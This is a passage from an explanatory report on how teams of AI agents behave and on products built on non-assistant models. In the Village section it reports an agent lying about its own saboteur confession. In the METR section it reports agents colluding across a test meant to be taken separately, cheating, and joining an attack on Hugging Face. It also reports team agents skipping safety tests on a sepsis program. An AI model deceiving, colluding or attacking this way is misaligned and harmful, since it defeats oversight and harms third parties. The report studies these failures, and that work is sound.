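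Teams with a single shared goal can also fail when each member does its own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents could not meet both targets, and the researchers measured how much safety they gave up.

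In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight programmers. With the three more capable models, the team's program caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's results alone, or in one kind of team, therefore don't predict how safely it will behave in another kind of team.

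Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Programmers who each worked on one part were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. Those who did notice were less likely to fix it. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models. It also shows how much of that gain the researchers could explain by whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

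| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Written safety requirements | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 32 points | 62% |

A group chat lets agents report problems but doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for them. The safety lead had that responsibility and permission to change any file. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The written requirements seem instead to have worked by making each programmer more cautious about its own part.

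This explanation has weaknesses. A language model judged from the transcripts whether agents had run tests, noticed problems and fixed them, and it had access to each program's score, which may have influenced its judgements. The three behaviours also explained less of the gap on the news task, where only Opus 4.7 showed a consistent link. The evidence for the safety lead's effect is stronger, because the researchers changed the team and measured the result. But results with the lead alone varied across models, and combining the lead with written requirements was more reliable. In a further test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped Opus 4.1 in a similar way.

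### A village and a Minecraft colony

Long runs reveal problems that a short test may miss. The AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest since April 2025, gives a group of agents their own computers, a group chat and a new goal most weeks. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents are the same models people use in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that staff rarely intervene. Each agent keeps notes because it can't hold months of events in its prompt. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the outside observer Kozobarich counts 27 agents and describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment.

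In one episode, the agents discussed how they might use a tool for asking people to do physical tasks. One proposed a worldwide artwork visible from a satellite, and another scaled this back to a scavenger hunt. The agents then called one another's ideas brilliant and kept adding more. Within five minutes, the hunt had become a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense on its own, but together they made the project too complicated, and it collapsed.

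In another, the agents were writing a game while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped record, but Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private notes with the chat. By the end of the day the group doubted its own records, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. Kozobarich thinks larger and more capable models will fix some of the Village's problems but won't by themselves give a group reliable ways to settle what happened.

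Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a shorter run, in which 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft with instructions to build a thriving civilisation. An agent called Ada became the leader, apparently because its name came first in the directory. On the first night, 22 agents died. They lost only the items they were carrying and came straight back to life, but the group became much more cautious. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop exploring and optional building, and to wait in lit shelters until they had short tasks to do.

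The group spent much of its remaining effort rationing food. An agent called Ines kept a ledger and approved requests, even for a single cooked fish. The colony had a clear leader, which had helped teams in some of the controlled tests, but this leader treated survival as the goal even though it had been told to build something. There was only one run and no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether 50 agents without a leader would have built more.

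### Giving up a task for the group

Agents can also cooperate too readily. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a security test that they were supposed to take separately. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some agents risked ruining their own chances of passing by running experiments to learn something useful to the others.

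One agent promised to take part in such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, reasoning that its instinct was against throwing away its remaining budget but that the benefit to the others was greater. METR could not confirm that it did. Another agent with a large budget left also agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

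These agents may have cared about the group, but an agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by making a sacrifice. Some also seem to have taken messages from coordinating agents as orders, and one reasoned that it "should obey collective". The agent that had first proposed a certain kind of experiment did not give way, and called off its own version after deciding that it carried too much risk for too little benefit.

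The incident is weak evidence about assistants with no joint training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain what they did, but METR didn't investigate it. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. METR also relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and warns that those agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

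### Is assistant training the cause?

Across these settings, assistants often coordinate poorly, but the studies don't show that assistant training is the cause, because they vary the model, prompt, team size and means of communication but use only assistants as agents. A team could also fail because its members are identical copies, because the software delivers messages late or because no one agent has all the information. Human teams have some of the same problems, so these can arise without assistant training.

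Assistant training is a more plausible cause of some failures than of others. Base models give more varied answers than their tuned versions, so training may well be part of why agents make similar choices. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that agents stay within their assigned tasks partly because training teaches them to follow specifications closely. The praise that inflated the scavenger hunt resembles the flattery that assistants direct at users. However, a few sentences of instruction fixed the clinic teams, so those assistants already had the necessary abilities.

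To settle the question, researchers would need to build the same team from three differently trained versions of one base model. The first would have ordinary assistant training, and the second would have the same training followed by practice in teams. The third would learn from records of people working together, without being trained as an assistant. All three would need similar amounts of training, the same software and the same tasks. Researchers would also have to test each version alone, since a more capable model may improve a team without being a better teammate.

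Existing studies make parts of this comparison. MARSHAL's self-play training made a small assistant slightly better at answering exam questions in groups, but agents doing that task don't compete for resources or divide responsibility for safety. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues fine-tune only one member of a team to cooperate and study whether its behaviour spreads to the others.

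The sepsis task would suit the full comparison because each team could be measured against a single agent. If only the assistants failed to test the finished program, their training would be the likely cause. If all three teams failed to test it, the more likely cause would be how the project manager had divided the work.

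## Company reports on products built on other kinds of model

A few companies already sell models they trained for something other than answering one user. Their reports cover larger systems than most academic experiments, and some draw on the behaviour of millions of customers. But each company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work.

### Persimmon and Ampersand

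In January 2026 the start-up humans& raised $480 million to build AI that helps people work together. It has since trained two models. Persimmon is a user model, like UserLM, and was trained to behave as people do. Ampersand, whose version 0.1 dates from October 2026, learned by talking to the people that Persimmon simulates.

The basic training loop is older than either model. *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* describes a version in which one language model stands in for a user with a goal and another acts as the assistant. The two exchange messages, and the simulated user judges whether the conversation achieved the goal. Training then adjusts the assistant's parameters according to how well the conversation went. The loop repeats with another goal, and no real person has to take part.

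humans& started from GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5, so Ampersand probably began with many of an assistant's habits. Persimmon then played the people in long simulations. When several people were talking, Ampersand could also choose to stay silent.

An ordinary chat model can't choose to stay silent, because its script always ends with the marker that opens an assistant turn. Suppose three colleagues have nearly agreed on a launch date. A summary from the model might help, or it might restart the argument. A rater who saw only the next message would probably prefer the summary to silence. A longer simulation of the conversation can show whether the group would have settled the date sooner without the summary. If so, training can reward silence.

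The method depends on how realistic the simulated people are. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* warns that reinforcement learning can exploit any unrealistic behavior in them. If an odd phrase makes a simulated user cooperate, enough training will teach the model to use it, even if no real person would react that way.

### Persimmon's realism scores

Persimmon scored 18% on humans&'s own test of realism, and its Ultra version scored 48%. These scores are hard to interpret outside that test because a perfect imitation's score would depend on the test's format. If judges see a person and a model side by side and have to pick the person, a perfect imitation would score 50%. If they label one conversation at a time, the scores should be compared with how often they label real people as human, which may be well below 100%.

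Results for another simulator show how much the choice of test matters. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes an academic project that, like humans&, trains simulated users as an environment for other models to learn in. One stage of the training covers 13 categories of realistic behaviour, including difficult behaviour. Adding this stage raised the simulator's score from 92.3 to 94.0 on one test of realism and from 73.9 to 80.2 on another. The simulators also scored 0.98 to 0.99 on control scenarios that called for no difficult behaviour, so the training hadn't made them difficult in every scenario.

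Ordinary chatbots can do very well on a different test of realism, the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute Turing tests, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* that it is "relatively easy" to prompt models to be indistinguishable from people. But a model in a Turing test only has to seem human for a few minutes to someone looking for signs of a machine. A simulated colleague in a training run has to pursue its own goals, lose patience and change plans about as often as real colleagues do, and a model that converses well might do none of this.

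### What Ampersand does well and badly

Ampersand tends to coach people who haven't asked for it. It may have inherited an assistant's readiness to advise from GLM-5.3, or it may have learned the habit in training with simulated people who welcomed advice more than real people would. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring how often GLM-5.3 gives unwanted coaching in the same conversations.

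Ampersand also scored lower on teamwork than Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading assistant. Ampersand's makers trained it specifically to work with groups, so this is a poor result for a customer choosing between the two. It is weaker evidence about the training method, because the two were built from different base models and Anthropic has far more computing power. A comparison with GLM-5.3 is more informative about the method.

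The biggest gap in the evidence is that humans& measured the outcomes on simulated users. Naous and colleagues point out that overly cooperative simulators make assistants look better than they are. Suh and colleagues found that high rewards from a simulated user may not carry over to real people. Ampersand's simulated users come from a model trained for realism, which should reduce this risk, but only a trial with real groups could show by how much.

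### Ampersand Tutor

humans& also makes a version for teaching, Ampersand Tutor, and here it can point to a test that somebody else designed. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) introduces a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. It starts from 462 transcripts of real one-to-one mathematics lessons with American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked the moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to approach, known as scaffolding, and pushing the child to reason harder.

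The benchmark stops the transcript at such a moment, and a language model then tutors for five turns while another language model plays the child. In one lesson, a child has just said "four fourths" when asked what 4/4 means. The tutor might offer a picture of a pizza cut into four slices or ask the child to explain the answer. A third model classifies what the tutor did, and the benchmark compares this with what most of the teachers thought a tutor should do at that point.

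Ampersand Tutor scored 0.754 on Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, compared with 0.500 for the model it started from. The benchmark ranks models by the average of two scores, one for 260 moments that required scaffolding and one for 260 that required a push. A tutor that only scaffolded couldn't average more than 0.5, because it would fail every moment that required a push, so Ampersand Tutor must have made both kinds of move. Its score doesn't quite show that it can tell the moments apart, since a tutor could use its five turns to do a little of each every time. Ai2 also measures how much a tutor's mix of moves changes between the two kinds of moment, which helps address this.

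Human tutors average only 0.32 on the same scale, but the teachers were looking for moments when tutoring could have gone better, so the transcripts over-represent human mistakes. The ranking also uses a prompt that explains the trade-off between helping and holding back. With a plain prompt to tutor well, all seven models that Ai2 first tested scored lower and tended to help too much. Ai2 links this to their training as helpful assistants, which rewards doing the hard part for the user. Better instructions therefore fix some of the problem, but the models given them still used a narrower range of strategies than human tutors and were less likely to step back and let a child work alone.

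None of these scores measures learning. The child in the test is simulated, and Ai2 says the results can't replace studies of real students. The classifier also detects rigorous pushes less reliably than scaffolding, which makes the rigorous-push half of the average noisier.

Simulated students cause similar problems in training. *StudentSim* (2026) describes two published methods. In the first, each possible reply from the tutor gets two scores, one from a model that predicts whether a student will answer correctly and one from a judge using a list of teaching criteria. Preference training combines the two scores. In the second, the tutor talks with an ordinary language model prompted to act as a student. The tutor earns a reward if this "student" can solve the problem afterwards and if a judge approves of the teaching. *StudentSim* objects that neither reward comes from a simulator trained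 on how real students behave.

Training a simulator on people, as humans& did with Persimmon, only partly answers that objection. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a simulated student with a plausible profile may not work through a problem as a real student with that profile would. The tutor can then adapt to a pace of learning that no real child has. The risk is greater when closely related models play the student, set the reward and judge the lesson, because the tutor can learn biases they share. The paper recommends comparing simulated students' errors with those of real students, including how long a misconception lasts and how the student recovers from it, and testing with unrelated models and real students.

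### Selling the simulation or the assistant

humans& sells an assistant, Boba, on the same model. A model trained to predict people has so far served the company mostly as a way to build something that helps them. This is a reasonable business, but it means that Boba's success or failure won't tell anyone how many customers want a model that isn't an assistant.

Simile is a more direct test of that demand because it sells the predictions themselves. The company says on its website that it is building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, after spending seven months training its model on recorded conversations, business meetings and data from published experiments on human behaviour. Its customers use simulated people to try out products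 and messages before a launch. One customer quoted by Simile says that it expanded the scope of their qualitative research fifteenfold, but the amount of research doesn't show whether the simulated customers were right.

The company's founders have a better-known figure for accuracy. Latent Space, a technology podcast, reports that simulated copies of real people reproduced those people's attitudes and behaviour 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. The calculation divides one rate of agreement by another:

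$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{how often the copy matches the person}}{\text{how often the person matches their own earlier answers}}$$

If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, a copy that matches them 68% of the time will score 85% (68/80). The division is fair, since a copy shouldn't be expected to be more consistent than the original. However, the result comes from academic research by Joon Park, one of Simile's founders, in which each copy was an existing chatbot with a long interview in its prompt. It doesn't measure the model that Simile has since trained. Park now thinks that prompting may not be enough, partly because people aren't rational and models optimised to be rational imitate them poorly.

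### Code completion and edit prediction

By far the most widely used non-assistant models complete programmers' code, without holding a conversation or playing a character. When a programmer types part of a line, the model suggests the rest in grey, and the programmer can accept it with one keystroke.

A plain text predictor sees only what comes before the cursor, while a programmer usually works in the middle of a file. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022), Bavarian and colleagues at OpenAI solved this by rearranging the training documents. They cut a document into a beginning $p$, a middle $m$ and an end $s$, then moved the middle to the end and marked the joins with special tokens. Ordinary next-token training on the rearranged text teaches the model

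$$P_\theta(m \mid p, s)$$

which is the probability of the missing piece given the text on both sides of it. Rearranging a large fraction of the documents did no harm to the model's ability to write from left to right.

Edit prediction models suggest a programmer's next change. If a programmer renames a variable in one place, the model may suggest the same change forty lines below. The suggestion depends on what the programmer has just done, which finished code doesn't record. When GitHub trained such a model for its Copilot product, its engineers first tried pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review. These showed the final result but not the order of the edits or the attempts that programmers abandoned, so GitHub recorded volunteers as they worked. The shortage of data about the process of work that Unger and Narayanan describe affects even programming, the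 profession that is supposed to have the best records.

Once the product is running, every suggestion produces a judgement, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. Cursor, which makes a code editor, explained in September 2025 how it trains on these judgements. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

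$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above a quarter. Ampersand faces a similar decision in a group conversation, but Cursor gets its answer from a real person within seconds. Its model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and the company could release a new version and collect enough data for the next step of training in about two hours.

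The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

Acceptance is a convenient but crude measure. GitHub reported in 2023 that Copilot users accepted nearly 30% of suggestions. Ignoring a suggestion takes almost no effort, so this rate is less discouraging than it may sound. GitHub's engineers later wrote that pursuing acceptance alone could favour large numbers of short, easy suggestions, and they began to count how many of the accepted characters programmers kept.

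### How close this comes to an amplifier

An edit predictor is the commercial product closest to an amplifier, because it continues the user's own work, though only by a few seconds or minutes. But it learns from all its users together, so it predicts what a typical programmer would do in this file. Its only information about the particular user comes from the file and the recent edits.

Training on acceptance moves it further from the idea. A programmer may accept code they would never have written, because it looks right or is better than what they had in mind. The reward then favours whatever people approve of, as assistant training does, and a convincing suggestion with a subtle error can receive the full 0.75.

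In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes a model that imitates one user's values and preferences to "amplify the principal—not replace them". The model would keep training on the user's writing, ask questions to fill gaps in what it knew about them, and generate long private reasoning to learn more from limited data. This is still a proposal, and no company has published results for anything like it at scale.

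Programming has moved towards agents, which are assistants that take a whole task, edit the files and run the tests. Cursor reported in February 2026 that its agent had twice as many users as its edit predictor, whereas a year earlier the edit predictor had about two and a half times as many users as the agent.

One reason is that completion can save only the time a programmer spends writing code. If that is two hours of an eight-hour day, a perfect edit predictor saves at most a quarter of the day, and the programmer still has to be there to accept its suggestions. An agent can work while the programmer does something else. Agents are also unusually easy to train on software, because tests can supply the reward. And as models became more reliable, handing over a whole task became less risky.

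The shift shows that programmers prefer a capable agent to a model that predicts their next few seconds of work. It is weak evidence against amplifiers in general, because programmers have never been offered a model that predicts their next day of work. But it does suggest that such a model would be hard to sell, since it would compete with an agent that may write better code than the user would have written that day.

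### Companion characters

Companion products such as Character.AI change the assistant's persona and little else. A user picks or writes a character, such as a detective or a girlfriend, and the model replies in that character's voice, one turn at a time. The reward often differs too. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), from the companion company Chai, describes training a reward model on signs that users would keep talking, then using it to choose among several possible replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model already old at the time, so the choice of reward accounts for the gain. The paper treats longer conversations as a sign that users found the chatbot more engaging, but they could also mean that lonely users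 found it harder to stop.
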